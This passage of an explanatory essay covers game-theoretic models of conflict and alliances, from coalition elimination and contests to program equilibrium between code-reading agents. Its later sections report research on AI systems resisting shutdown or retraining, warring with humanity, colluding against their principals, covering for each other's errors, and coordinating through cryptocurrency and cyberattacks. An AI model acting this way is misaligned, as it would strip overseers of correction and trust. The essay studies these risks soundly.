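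If a fourth player with a power of 10 joins, the original three will combine to eliminate it, even though it is the strongest. They hold 12 of the total power of 22, which is a majority. They can use it safely, because once the newcomer has gone they are back in the situation where no pair dares to form. Their shares of the prize also rise. The weakest player's share, for instance, goes from 3/22 (about 14%) to 3/12 (25%). The newcomer can't persuade one or two of them to join it instead, because it would outweigh its partners (even 4 and 5 together have only 9) and could remove them afterwards.

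Small changes in power can reverse these outcomes. If the newcomer had a power of 13, it would have a majority and could eliminate everyone else. If the weakest of the original three grew from 3 to 4, the three would have powers of 4, 4 and 5. The two equal players could then remove the player with 5, since neither could go on to remove the other. This purge would result from one player's small gain in power, though an observer might attribute it to new hatred.

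The outcome for 3, 4, 5 and 10 is different in Niou and Ordeshook's model, where all four countries are essential and so all four survive. The outcomes differ because a threatened country in this model can hand over resources. The country with 10 could give 6 to the country with 5, which would then hold 11, exactly half of the total and as much as any country in the model wants. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, players can't transfer power, so the strongest player can't make itself less threatening. Whether the strongest players are eliminated may therefore depend on whether they can give away some of their power.

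Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin also assume that the winners lose nothing by eliminating a player. If removing the powerful fourth player destroyed half of the prize, the weakest survivor would get a quarter of the remainder, or 12.5% of the original prize, and would do better to leave that player alone.

### Alliances that have to fight

Most alliances have to fight for what they win, which gives each member a reason to leave the fighting to the others. Suppose A, B and C compete for a contract worth 90. Each spends money to compete, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest. If all three compete alone, each does best to spend 20 when the other two do the same. Each then has a one in three chance of winning 90, which is worth 30 on average, so it nets 10 after subtracting the 20 it spent.

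Now suppose A and B pool their spending and agree to split the contract equally if they win. If C spends a little more, it improves its chance of getting 90, whereas A would improve its chance of getting only 45, and B would benefit equally without spending more. A and B therefore cut their spending.

| | A and B each spend | C spends | Chance that C loses | A and B each net | C nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
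| All compete alone | 20 | 20 | 2/3 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B ally and share peacefully | 5 | 20 | 1/3 | 10 | 40 |
| A and B ally, then fight over the contract | 1.8 | 14.4 | 1/5 | 2.7 | 57.6 |

A and B gain nothing by allying, even if they share peacefully, while C nets four times as much as before. In the last row, the allies know that if they beat C, they will fight a second contest against each other and each spend another 22.5. This makes winning worth much less to them, so they spend very little on beating C.

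Bloch reports that several economists have reached this result in three-player models. Two players have no reason to ally against a third unless they are stronger together than the sum of their separate efforts. But if all three made peace, each would get 30 and waste nothing, and in some models all the players usually form a single coalition. Economists therefore have to explain both why rivals form alliances at all and why, when they do, they don't all join the same one.

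Free-riding may be part of the answer, because it reduces spending on conflict. Four firms competing separately for the same contract would net about 5.6 each. As two pairs that share peacefully, they would spend less and net about 16.9 each. Pairs in this simple contest wouldn't last, since either pair could gain more by breaking up while the other stayed together. But in a model where the winning allies also produce something together and then contend over it, Garfinkel (2002) finds that the lower spending is enough to support stable alliances under reasonable conditions.

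People seem to be better allies than these models predict. In Ke, Konrad and Morath's experiment in *Brothers in Arms*, alliance members free-rode far less than the standard theory implies, even though they had no direct contact, couldn't communicate and didn't meet again. Loyalty could explain this, and the survey *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances* includes in-group favouritism among the influences on how alliances fight. If loyalty is the reason, agents without it might find alliances less useful than people do, unless contracts or monitoring replaced it.

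Human allies still fight over the winnings. In a later experiment, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that victorious allies were more likely to fight each other if sharing peacefully would have given them unequal amounts. Expecting such a fight also made the alliance less effective against its enemy. Letting allies declare in advance that they wouldn't attack each other made no difference, as one would expect of promises that nobody enforces.

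A group can reduce free-riding by dividing the winnings according to how much each member contributes to the fight. But Bloch describes a result in which two equal groups both choose this rule over equal sharing and end up worse off, because all their members put more into fighting. The groups are in a prisoner's dilemma even if no member enjoys war, since a group that didn't reward fighting would lose to one that did.

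Alliances can also prevent fighting. In a model by the political scientist James Morrow that Bloch describes, a country considers attacking a neighbour and doesn't know whether a third country would defend the neighbour. Maintaining an alliance is a burden, so the third country offers one only if its losses from war would be low enough that it would fight. The potential attacker sees the alliance and holds back. Early work on historical data fits this. Defensive alliances went with fewer wars and offensive ones with more. Whether allies keep their word is less clear. One early count found that only 27% did, but later researchers checked what each treaty required and put the figure nearer to 75%.

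### Friends, enemies and two camps

Structural balance theory, which grew out of the psychologist Fritz Heider's work in the 1940s, starts from who likes and dislikes whom. In the models described so far, players choose allies by what they could gain, and attitudes have come up only as a possible reason why people make better allies than those models predict.

Consider three people, each pair of whom are either friends or enemies. There are four cases:

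1. All three are friends. This is comfortable for everyone.
2. Two are friends and both dislike the third. This is comfortable too, since the friends agree about whom to dislike.
3. One person has two friends who are enemies of each other. That person is under pressure to take sides or to reconcile them.
4. All three are enemies. Any two of them have a reason to make friends against the third.

Heider proposed that people find the last two cases uncomfortable and change their feelings until they reach one of the first two, which the theory calls balanced.

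Cartwright and Harary (1956) extended this to a whole society. If every pair of people are either friends or enemies, and every group of three is balanced, then any person, say Ann, forms one camp with her friends, and her enemies form the other.

- Two of Ann's friends must be friends with each other. Otherwise Ann would have two friends who were enemies, as in case 3.
- Two of Ann's enemies must also be friends with each other. Otherwise they and Ann would all be enemies, as in case 4.
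- A friend of Ann's and an enemy of Ann's must be enemies. Otherwise the friend would be on good terms with two people who were enemies, which is case 3 again.

Everyone therefore likes everyone in their own camp and dislikes everyone in the other. If Ann has no enemies, the whole society is one friendly camp. Otherwise there are two hostile camps. Such patterns would rarely arise by chance. Among six people there are 15 pairs, and 32,768 ways to mark the pairs as friends or enemies. Only 32 of these are balanced, and 31 of the 32 have two camps.

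The theorem depends heavily on case 4, because if three people can remain mutual enemies without discomfort, the society can divide into any number of hostile camps. The theorem also requires everyone to have an opinion about everyone else, which is plausible in a village or among great powers but less so in a large economy where most parties ignore one another.

The theorem describes where feelings settle if people adjust them to make them consistent. It doesn't show that an agent without feelings would behave the same way. Such an agent could buy fuel from two firms that were sabotaging each other and lose nothing. Payoffs can sometimes produce the same pattern, though. When the players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 combined against the player with 10, they acted as though an enemy's enemy were a friend. But they stopped attacking one another because no two of them could trust each other, not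 because they had come to like each other.

### Predicting the sides in the Second World War

The political scientists Axelrod and Bennett tested a related idea in *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993). They scored how well each pair of 17 European countries should get along, based on ethnic conflict, religion, border disputes, type of government and past wars. A country was "frustrated" if it was in a different camp from countries it should get along with, or in the same camp as countries it should not. Large countries counted for more. Each country in turn could switch camps if that reduced its frustration.

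Because the scores are mutual, every such switch also lowers the system's total frustration, weighted by size. The countries can be divided in only a finite number of ways, so the switching must end, and it ends at a division that no single country wants to leave. There can be several such divisions. Axelrod and Bennett compared the process to a ball rolling into one of the valleys of a landscape, where the starting point determines which valley it reaches.

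Using data from 1936, they found two such divisions among the 65,536 possible. The one with less frustration put 15 of the 17 countries on the side they took in the war, misplacing only Poland and Portugal. The other was an anti-Soviet alignment. Only 154 of the 65,536 divisions match the real one on at least 15 countries, so a random division would do this well about once in 425 tries.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because Axelrod and Bennett chose the five factors decades after the war and tested them on a single alignment. The result also depends on requiring every country to join one of two camps. Hatamian's *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players* shows that Portugal leaves the Axis camp if countries can be neutral, or if the model takes account of the distance between them. Galam's *Comment on "A landscape theory of aggregation"*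 (1998) argues that most of the results Axelrod and Bennett claimed for the model don't follow from it.

Even if the prediction is sound, it doesn't clearly favour the psychological explanation. Similar religions and governments might make two countries like each other, but a border dispute is partly a conflict over land, and each side learns something from a past war about what the other might do next. The scores combine liking with interests, so their success can't show which mattered.

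### Trade and stable alliances

*Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) returns to what countries gain and lose from alliances. Jackson and Nei note that this approach is quite different from the balance literature's idea that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". In their model, a country and some of its allies can attack a target together. They win if they are stronger than the target and those of its allies that haven't joined the attack, after allowing for any advantage that defenders have. A network of alliances is "war-stable" if nobody could win such an attack, no new alliance would make a winning attack possible, and dropping any existing alliance would leave its members open to attack. The model includes the last condition because alliances take resources to maintain, so countries drop the ones they don't need.

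Three equally strong countries, A, B and C, can't satisfy all of this if defenders have no special advantage:

- With no alliances, nobody can win a war. But any two countries could ally and conquer the third.
- If only A and B are allies, they can already conquer C.
- If B is allied with both A and C, then A and B can attack C, whose only ally is now among the attackers.
- If all three are allies, any two can turn on the third.

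Jackson and Nei prove that larger networks have the same problem. A country needs allies for protection, but each ally could also attack it. Nuclear weapons would remove the problem only in a world unlike ours, where practically every country had them and so none needed allies.

Trade discourages attacks in two ways. Countries keep alliances they don't need for defence because the alliances bring in income, and the extra allies deter attackers. An attacker also loses its trade with the victim. Suppose A, B and C are allies, and A and B could each take spoils worth 10 by conquering C. They will attack if each earns only 8 from trading with C, but not if each earns 12.

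Alliances and wars have changed in the direction the model predicts. From 1816 to 1950, a country had about 2.5 alliances on average, and an alliance had a 70% chance of still existing five years later. From 1951 to 2003, the average was 10.5 alliances, and the chance of surviving five years was 95%. Wars per pair of countries per year fell by about 90%, from 0.00056 in 1820–1959 to 0.00005 in 1960–2000. The number of countries grew, which increases the number of pairs, but wars per country also fell by two thirds. Meanwhile, world exports rose from 7% of output in 1950 to 25% in 2012.

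Jackson and Nei accept that this doesn't prove that trade caused the peace, since incomes, democracy and nuclear weapons spread in the same period. The total volume of trade is also a poor predictor of peace. Pacific Standard's *War and Peace … and International Trade* points out that exports had reached 12% of world output in 1913, just before the First World War, and didn't return to that level until 1973. The number of trading partners fits better. An average country had about three in 1870 and now has between 17 and 34, depending on the definition. Jackson and Nei also cite work on 1950–2000 which found that two countries tended to have fewer military disputes with each other when they traded more with each other, but more disputes when they traded more with everyone else. A country with many other trading partners presumably has less to lose by fighting any one of them.

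Their data also count against the idea that countries divide neatly into two camps. The United States was allied with both India and Pakistan, and with both Israel and Saudi Arabia, which is unstable according to balance theory. Between 1823 and 2003, 95 wars had three or more countries on at least one side, and none of them was between two fully allied blocs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jackson and Nei don't count a side with one or two countries as a bloc. Still, only 61% of the possible alliances among attackers and 33% of those among defenders existed, so countries often fought alongside others they had no treaty with.

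### Groups that police their own members

If groups form anyway, they need not fight each other, as James Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin argued in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996). They pointed out that theories of ethnic conflict tend to predict far more of it than occurs. In their count of African cases, only about one in two thousand pairs of neighbouring groups that might have fought in a given year did so.

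In Fearon and Laitin's model, people from two groups meet repeatedly and can cheat each other. Members of each group know one another's past behavior but can't tell individual outsiders apart. Someone who would soon get a bad reputation for cheating members of their own group can therefore cheat outsiders without being identified by them. Fearon and Laitin found two ways to prevent this.

One way to deter cheating between two groups is the threat of a feud. If a member of one group cheats a member of the other, the victim's group stops cooperating with the cheat's whole group. As long as everyone expects this, nobody cheats. But a single misunderstanding can start the feud, which then hurts many people who did nothing wrong.

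Alternatively, each group can punish its own members. The victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the cheat's group to deal with it. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cheats a cooperative outsider gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round, its own group requires it to cooperate with a fellow member who defects, so it gets 0 instead of 3. If each agent values the next round at 90% of the present one, that loss is worth 2.7 today, so cheating leaves the cheat worse off. The punisher gets 5 instead of 3, so it has an incentive to punish. If the cheat refuses to cooperate, it gains 1 now but faces the same punishment in the next round, so it does better to accept the punishment the first time.

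This arrangement handles mistakes much better, because one bad act leads to one punishment. It also doesn't require affection for outsiders or loyalty to insiders. The group matters only because its members can identify one another. In the port, firms that use the same developer's systems might be able to read one another's logs when outsiders can't. They could then punish a member that had falsified a rival's bookings.

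Fearon and Laitin's argument covers quarrels between individuals better than wars that a group's leaders want. A group must be willing, as well as able, to find and punish its own offenders, which is unlikely if they acted on its behalf. A group that can identify and punish members for cheating outsiders can also punish them for holding back in a fight with those outsiders. That would solve the free-riding problem that weakened A and B's alliance, and can make the group more dangerous.

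## What changes when the parties are AI agents

Many of the fights described so far happen because one side can't make a believable promise. Firm B wants to promise A a fair share of the fuel depot next year, but A can't check what B will do once B is stronger. Software could be different in principle, because a program's behaviour depends on its code, and another program can read that code before acting.

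### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose firms A and B meet only once in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but each leaves the choice to a program that first reads the other firm's program. In this larger game, each firm's move is its choice of program. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing only its own program.

The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both firms submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot defects and A gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the firms have no court and will never meet again.

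CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch points out that one irrelevant change, such as an added comment, ends the cooperation. Two developers who coded the same idea separately would produce programs that defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Copies of CliqueBot thus act like members of a closed clan, never harming one another and attacking everyone else, without any loyalty or hatred.

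### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues study an alternative called FairBot, which searches for a formal proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. The proof must be in a system of arithmetic that can express claims about what programs do.

Two FairBots look as if they should get stuck, since each needs a proof about the other, and what the other does depends on whether it finds a proof too. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they don't. It concerns any statement P. If the formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P. The argument for cooperation goes like this:

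1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose P had a proof. Each FairBot would find that the other was going to cooperate, and would cooperate itself. P would then be true.
3. Step 2 relies only on the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry out the same reasoning. It therefore proves "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P.
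5. A proof of P therefore exists, so both FairBots find what they need and cooperate.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose the system proves "if P has a proof, then P is true", and add the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system can then prove that P has no proof in the original one. If P has no proof there, the added assumption causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Assuming that P is false therefore leads to a contradiction, so the original system proves P.

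The same argument doesn't lead to mutual defection, because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation and has no matching rule for proofs of defection. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

In the table below, each program comes in two versions, written in different programming languages. Both firms get the same payoff in every pairing.

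| | CliqueBot 1 | CliqueBot 2 | FairBot 1 | FairBot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot 1** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot 2** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot 1** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **FairBot 2** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

FairBot cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate in return, whoever wrote it, so it doesn't recreate the clan. But it can't make an existing clan cooperate with outsiders. A CliqueBot defects against FairBot, so FairBot defects too.

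A rule that ignores an agent's origins can still exclude some agents. FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. They prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against an unconditional cooperator for a higher payoff. They defend this by comparing the unconditional cooperator to a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host seriously ill, since nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting friends. They admit the example is a joke, but a port run by PrudentBots would be divided between firms that retaliate when attacked and firms that don't, and the second group could include any firm too trusting or too weak to retaliate.

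### From proofs to real systems

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Their most artificial assumption is that each program sees the code the other is actually running. A program could send the other FairBot's code and run something else.

Even an honest exchange covers only the present. In the fuel depot example, A attacked because B couldn't commit to leaving it 0.6 of the depot in the second period. If A could read that commitment in B's code, peace would be worth 1.6 to A and war 1.5, so A would not attack. But B's owner might install different software next year, so A would need to trust the owner as well as the program.

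Computation is another difficulty, since FairBot as described may search forever for a proof. Critch proved that versions with a limit on proof length also cooperate if the limit is high enough, but *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the required limit as an open problem. Proofs about a language model would be harder still, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers instead of a few lines of logic.

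A program could instead simulate the other by running its code, then copy what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other endlessly, so each has to cooperate without running the simulation in a small share of cases, say 5%. Against such a program, one that always defects would get 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, well short of the 3 it could have had by cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) relates programs of this kind to players in a repeated game. Simulation avoids the proofs, but the program still needs the other's real code.

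Real agents would probably have only partial information about one another. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) model programs that receive a belief about the other program rather than its full code. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread. They note that agents may know little about each other except that they share a model family or company. Clans could then re-form, because an agent willing to cooperate with anyone who reciprocates might end up cooperating only with its developer's other agents, the only ones it can trust to reciprocate.

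Reading one another's code also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Duclaux and colleagues show that mutual defection remains a program equilibrium, because a firm facing a program that always defects can't get more than 1 whatever it submits. With three agents the choice is harder. Barasz and colleagues list as an open problem how three agents that can read one another's code would split a prize by majority, which is the same problem as the dispute over the cranes. Binding commitments could make this worse for the firm left out. Without them, C can always tempt one of the allies away with a better offer, but it can't do so if A and B have written their 50–50 split into code that neither can change.

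### Copies that reason alike

Copies of an agent could cooperate without reading each other's code if the argument Hofstadter called superrationality is sound, because they are bound to make the same choice. Barasz and colleagues quote a version from the game theorist J. V. Howard, who compares the players to two good students getting the same answer to the same arithmetic problem.

This argument differs from the one for FairBot. FairBot's cooperation depends on what it can prove about the other program, so a firm that switched to defection would lose its partner's cooperation. Howard's players have no such deterrent against each other. Each cooperates only because it believes its own choice determines what the other will do.

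A causal decision theorist, who judges an act only by what it causes, rejects that step. A's choice has no effect on a copy running on another machine, so A still does better by defecting, even though both copies will reason this way and get 1 each. On this view, their situation is unfortunate, but neither has made a mistake.

The disagreement is about which probability A should use. Let q be the chance that the other player makes the same choice as A. If A treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%, so the players don't have to be perfect copies. The causal theorist uses a fixed chance r that the other cooperates, whatever A does. Cooperating is then worth 3r and defecting 1 + 4r, which is larger for every r. Even if A ought to treat its choice as evidence,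 a trained system might not reason that way.

Copies with the same goal don't need Howard's argument to cooperate. If A's and B's agents both want the port to move as much cargo as possible, sabotage hurts both of them, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. Copies face one when they serve different owners and each counts only its own owner's profit. Howard's argument matters then, but it gives them no reason to spare anyone who reasons differently.

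### Secrets and clashing commitments

Clifton and colleagues consider the main causes of costly conflict between rational agents and ask whether capable AI systems could remove them. They see some reason for optimism about one cause, private information. In the earlier bluffing example, A demanded 0.9 of the prize because B's costs of fighting might be high, and B fought if its costs were low. If B could prove that its costs were low by opening its systems to inspection, A would demand 0.6, or slightly less, and avoid the war. A would then take silence as a sign of high costs, so the possibility of proof alone sometimes gives every agent a reason to disclose.

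In other cases disclosure is dangerous. Japan couldn't have shown Russia its real strength in 1904 without giving away its plan of attack. Conditional disclosure is meant to solve this problem by having B reveal its strength, including a secret technology behind it, only if A has committed not to use the secret against B. The two then settle the dispute by a lottery that gives each the same odds of winning as a war would. Alternatively, the agents could copy themselves and have the copies inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. Clifton and colleagues cite a result by DiGiovanni and Clifton that agents able to disclose and commit in this way always have an efficient equilibrium available.

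Such agents could also make treaties binding by jointly building a successor system whose goal is to carry them out. This would help when power is shifting. It would also help when a prize can't be divided, because the sides could hold a lottery for it and the loser couldn't go back on the result.

Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why capable agents might fight anyway:

- Making oneself transparent may take time and effort, and an agent that stops to do it could fall dangerously behind a rival that doesn't.
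- AI systems may become able to launch destructive attacks before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. During that period they might be little better than people at solving these problems.
- Some agents may be too complex to verify. The only way to learn how willing they are to fight might be to run expensive simulations of them, and even then an observer might doubt that it had seen the real system.

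The first two reasons apply most strongly to early systems, which include the human-level agents at issue here.

Commitments can also cause fights. Suppose A and B must divide 100 crane hours, and each must commit to a minimum demand of 40 or 60 before it knows the other's choice. If both insist on 60, they fight and each ends up with the equivalent of 20. Let q be the chance that the other insists on 60. Insisting on 60 is worth 60(1 − q) + 20q, or 60 − 40q, while asking for 40 always yields 40. An agent should insist on 60 if it thinks q is below one half. If both think so, they both insist on 60 and fight, even though neither has a secret and each keeps its word.

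In this case the ability to commit causes the problem, since an agent that couldn't bind itself could still back down. Clifton and colleagues accept that better commitment might increase conflict overall, for example by encouraging agents to make more threats. One remedy is a second commitment that takes effect only if the first ones clash, such as "if our demands turn out to be incompatible, we will bargain again under these rules", though the agents might also disagree about the rules.

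Their last cause is a preference for conflict. An agent might want to hurt its rival, want to punish it indefinitely for refusing a deal, or enjoy risk. Clifton and colleagues think it unlikely that an agent would care so little about its losses that no deal could tempt it, but training could produce milder preferences for conflict. For example, a system scored on its lead over a rival gains by giving up 1 point if the rival loses 3. A system that learns from records of human behaviour could also learn biases that those people would disown. Being better at reading code wouldn't remove a taste for revenge that an agent learned in training.

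### War between AI systems and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems that have roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with human goals. He thinks the usual causes of war would be especially strong in this case.

First, humanity and the AI systems would each struggle to judge who would win a war. Scores on tests of AI ability don't convert into chances of victory, the two sides have never fought before, and many human weapons might do nothing to software. This uncertainty could lead to war if both sides are optimistic, but not if they are uncertain in the same way. If war would destroy a fifth of what the sides are fighting over, no deal is possible once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%, for example if humanity put its chances at 70% and the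 AI systems put theirs at 60%. Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree in this way because they may analyse evidence differently and many people may go on thinking of AI systems as docile tools.

Second, power could shift quickly. AI systems improve, sometimes in jumps, as developers add data and computing power, and they may eventually improve themselves. Goldstein adds that some obvious compromises would also shift power. An agreement on whether humans keep an off-switch, or whether AI systems may upgrade themselves, changes who would win the next dispute. Each side would therefore have reason to refuse terms it could otherwise accept.

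Third, a war might be hard to limit. Opponents often respect visible lines, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians, because each expects the other to do the same. AI systems may have no civilians and no territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Neither side would then know what limits to observe in return for the other's restraint.

Only some of this applies to conflict among AI systems. Two systems, A and B, could have similar weaknesses and similar things to protect, which might make restraint easier to arrange, though that restraint would not necessarily protect people nearby. The problem of sudden growth remains. If A's developer is about to release a much stronger model, B is in the position of a declining power, and it may have weeks to act instead of years.

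Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law. AI systems are property, so a company can shut down or retrain one whose goals differ from its own, as companies routinely do with outdated software. A capable system with different goals would have reason to resist, and people would have reason to disable it permanently. In their model, each side can attack or ignore the other.

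| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein don't think a legal right not to be shut down would solve it, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect the right as AI systems grew stronger. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. No court could enforce a promise between the two sides not to destroy each other, since the victim of a breach would no longer exist to sue. But courts could enforce many small exchanges, such as computing power in return for medical research, and each side would lose the future gains from trade if it destroyed the other.

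Suppose trade raised the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side. Attacking a peaceful partner would still bring 5,000, so a side would now do better by keeping the peace with such a partner. Mutual attack would remain an equilibrium, though, because a side that stayed peaceful while the other attacked would get 0 instead of 1,000. With these numbers, each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below one half. Salib and Goldstein accept that their version also has two equilibria, and argue that legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

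The proposal has limits, which its proponents accept. An AI system powerful enough to win with almost no losses would have little reason to trade, and one with property could use it to become that powerful. They reply that war would be practically certain without rights, so granting rights could at worst delay it. That reply follows from the payoffs they chose, and someone who thinks war is less likely without rights will find it less convincing. Rights might work better between AI systems than between AI systems and humans. Firms in the port mostly quarrel over berths and fuel, which an ordinary court can handle, and a right to sue would give an agent an alternative to sabotage.

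### AI systems as a single bloc

Salib and Goldstein treat "AIs" as one player. They suggest that the first human-level system might run as millions of copies, which would behave like a single decision-maker if they shared a goal and could coordinate. On this view, there would be little factional violence among AI systems because there would be no factions, and the important division would be between AIs and humans.

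The work on program equilibrium gives the idea some support. Agents that can inspect one another could reach agreements that people can't join, because a person has no source code to show. FairBot would have to defect against a human, since it could prove nothing about what the human would do. Levine warns that mutually transparent agents could collude against the people they work for, in ways those people can neither match nor detect. Cooperation between AI agents is therefore not always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to model agents that are supposed to check one another's work, and in their model "cooperation" means covering up for each other.

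Agents with different designs might organise too. Goldstein imagines AI systems that poll one another online, pool money in cryptocurrencies and punish defectors with cyberattacks. They might begin with strikes against companies that employ them, then fund shared research, and eventually pay for their own police forces.

However, easy communication doesn't give agents a common goal. A million copies of one model can have a million different sets of instructions, and if each cares about its own task, they have things to fight over. A bloc would also have to divide whatever it won, and as in the example of the three firms and their cranes, a majority can always gain by cutting someone out. Binding commitments might hold a bloc together, but half its members could equally use them to unite against the other half.

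Goldstein suggests keeping AI systems diverse, so that they find it harder to act together against humanity, and giving each a strong attachment to a particular human state. This might make a single AI bloc less likely but factions more likely. Agents that think in very different ways would find it harder to verify one another's promises, and agents attached to rival states would already have a reason to take sides.

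### Agents that work for rival owners

AI agents could also fight because their owners want them to. Suppose A's agent has no preferences of its own and does exactly what its owner asks. If the owner wants the fuel depot, the agent acts as though it wanted the depot too. All the earlier calculations apply unchanged, since they use only what each side gains and loses. An obedient agent can launch a preventive attack for an owner who fears a rival's growth, just as a human employee could.

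Owners can pass their prejudices on to their agents. If an owner refuses to deal with firms from another ethnic group, the agent will turn down those firms' contracts without having any feelings about them. A researcher who tested the agent by itself, under neutral instructions, might find no favouritism or hostility. Human psychology would therefore still affect the conflict as long as people set the agents' goals, even if the agents themselves lacked it.

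Delegation could also make fighting more attractive. If machines do the fighting and each owner's expected loss falls from 0.1 of the prize to 0.02, the range of deals that both owners prefer to war shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04. A much smaller shift in power, or a much smaller error about who would win, is then enough to prevent a deal. Whether losses fall depends on what the machines destroy, since owners might lose more from wrecked control systems at a port than from a brawl on the docks. Owners may also have little choice about delegating. Levine argues that competition pushes people to hand decisions to systems they don't understand, because those who refuse fall behind.

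Delegation and the single bloc are to some extent alternatives. Agents that stay loyal to rival owners will carry on the owners' quarrels, while agents that make peace with one another against instructions have begun to act as a group of their own. The owners can avoid both outcomes by agreeing to let their agents settle disputes, but each has to believe that the other has given its agent the same permission.

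They might also make threats less harmful. Clifton and colleagues describe "surrogate goals", in which an owner designs an agent to respond to a threat of something harmless, such as running a simulation of clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against the owner's real interests. B can then demand fuel by threatening to simulate clouds rather than to wreck A's cranes. B gets the same concessions as before, and if bargaining fails and B carries out the threat, the cranes still work. But B will make the harmless threat only if it believes that A's agent would give way to it, so B again needs a way to check A's program.

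## Evidence from people and other primates

The models of bargaining and alliances can produce fighting among agents that have no feelings about groups. People do have such feelings, so human wars might depend on them even in situations where agents without them would also fight.

### The case for an evolved group psychology

If natural selection gave humans instincts for group conflict, signs of them should appear in young children and perhaps in our closest relatives. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) reports signs in both. Children begin to prefer their own group at another's expense early in life, which suggests that they don't learn this preference entirely from their culture. In humans, the hormone oxytocin seems to promote both cooperation within groups and defensive aggression against rival ones, and Lemoine and colleagues argue that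 it plays a similar role in chimpanzees.

Chimpanzees patrol the borders of their territory together, moving silently and staying closer to one another than usual. Many patrol members are unrelated, and a chimpanzee that stays behind still benefits from the territory, so patrols have the same free-riding problem as human alliances. Lemoine and colleagues think bonds built over years of contact hold the patrols together. Encounters with neighbours are hostile in nearly every well-studied population, and in most of these populations chimpanzees have killed members of other groups. The review concludes that the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably had the prerequisites for parochial altruism, which means costly help for one's own group combined with hostility to other groups.

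But chimpanzees are careful about when they fight. When researchers played a strange male's call through a loudspeaker, only parties with at least three adult males approached it. Such experiments and mathematical models together suggest that chimpanzees enter a contest when they outnumber their opponents by about three to two. Researchers have also recorded no killings between groups at two sites in West Africa. At Fongoli in Senegal, the chimpanzees live at low density in a very large range. At Bossou in Guinea, human settlements surround the community, and nobody has seen it meet another group. An inherited urge to attack when the odds are good would produce much the same behaviour as weighing losses against gains. The chimpanzee evidence therefore supports the psychological explanation without counting against the structural one.

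### Favouring an arbitrary group

If group feeling alone is enough to divide people, they should take sides even when they have nothing to fight over. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel tested this with the minimal group experiment, which sorts subjects into groups by an arbitrary label and measures whether they favour their own. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the version Tajfel and his colleagues published in 1971. Subjects aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The researchers then assigned them to groups at random, but privately told each one which group they were in and that their answers had decided it. Nobody knew who else was in their group.

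Each subject then divided rewards between two other people, knowing only their code numbers and groups. Suppose the options were these:

| Insider gets | Outsider gets | What the option offers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | The largest total, and the most for the insider |
| 13 | 13 | Equal shares |
| 7 | 1 | The largest lead for the insider |

A subject who only wanted to help the insider would choose the first row. The last row puts the insider ahead of the outsider, but gives the insider 12 fewer points and the outsider 24 fewer. Tajfel's subjects consistently favoured their own group, even when this reduced the total for both groups. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) reports that subjects in such experiments tend to aim for the largest total, the most for their own group, or the largest lead over the other group. Only the last of these aims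 looks much like hostility.

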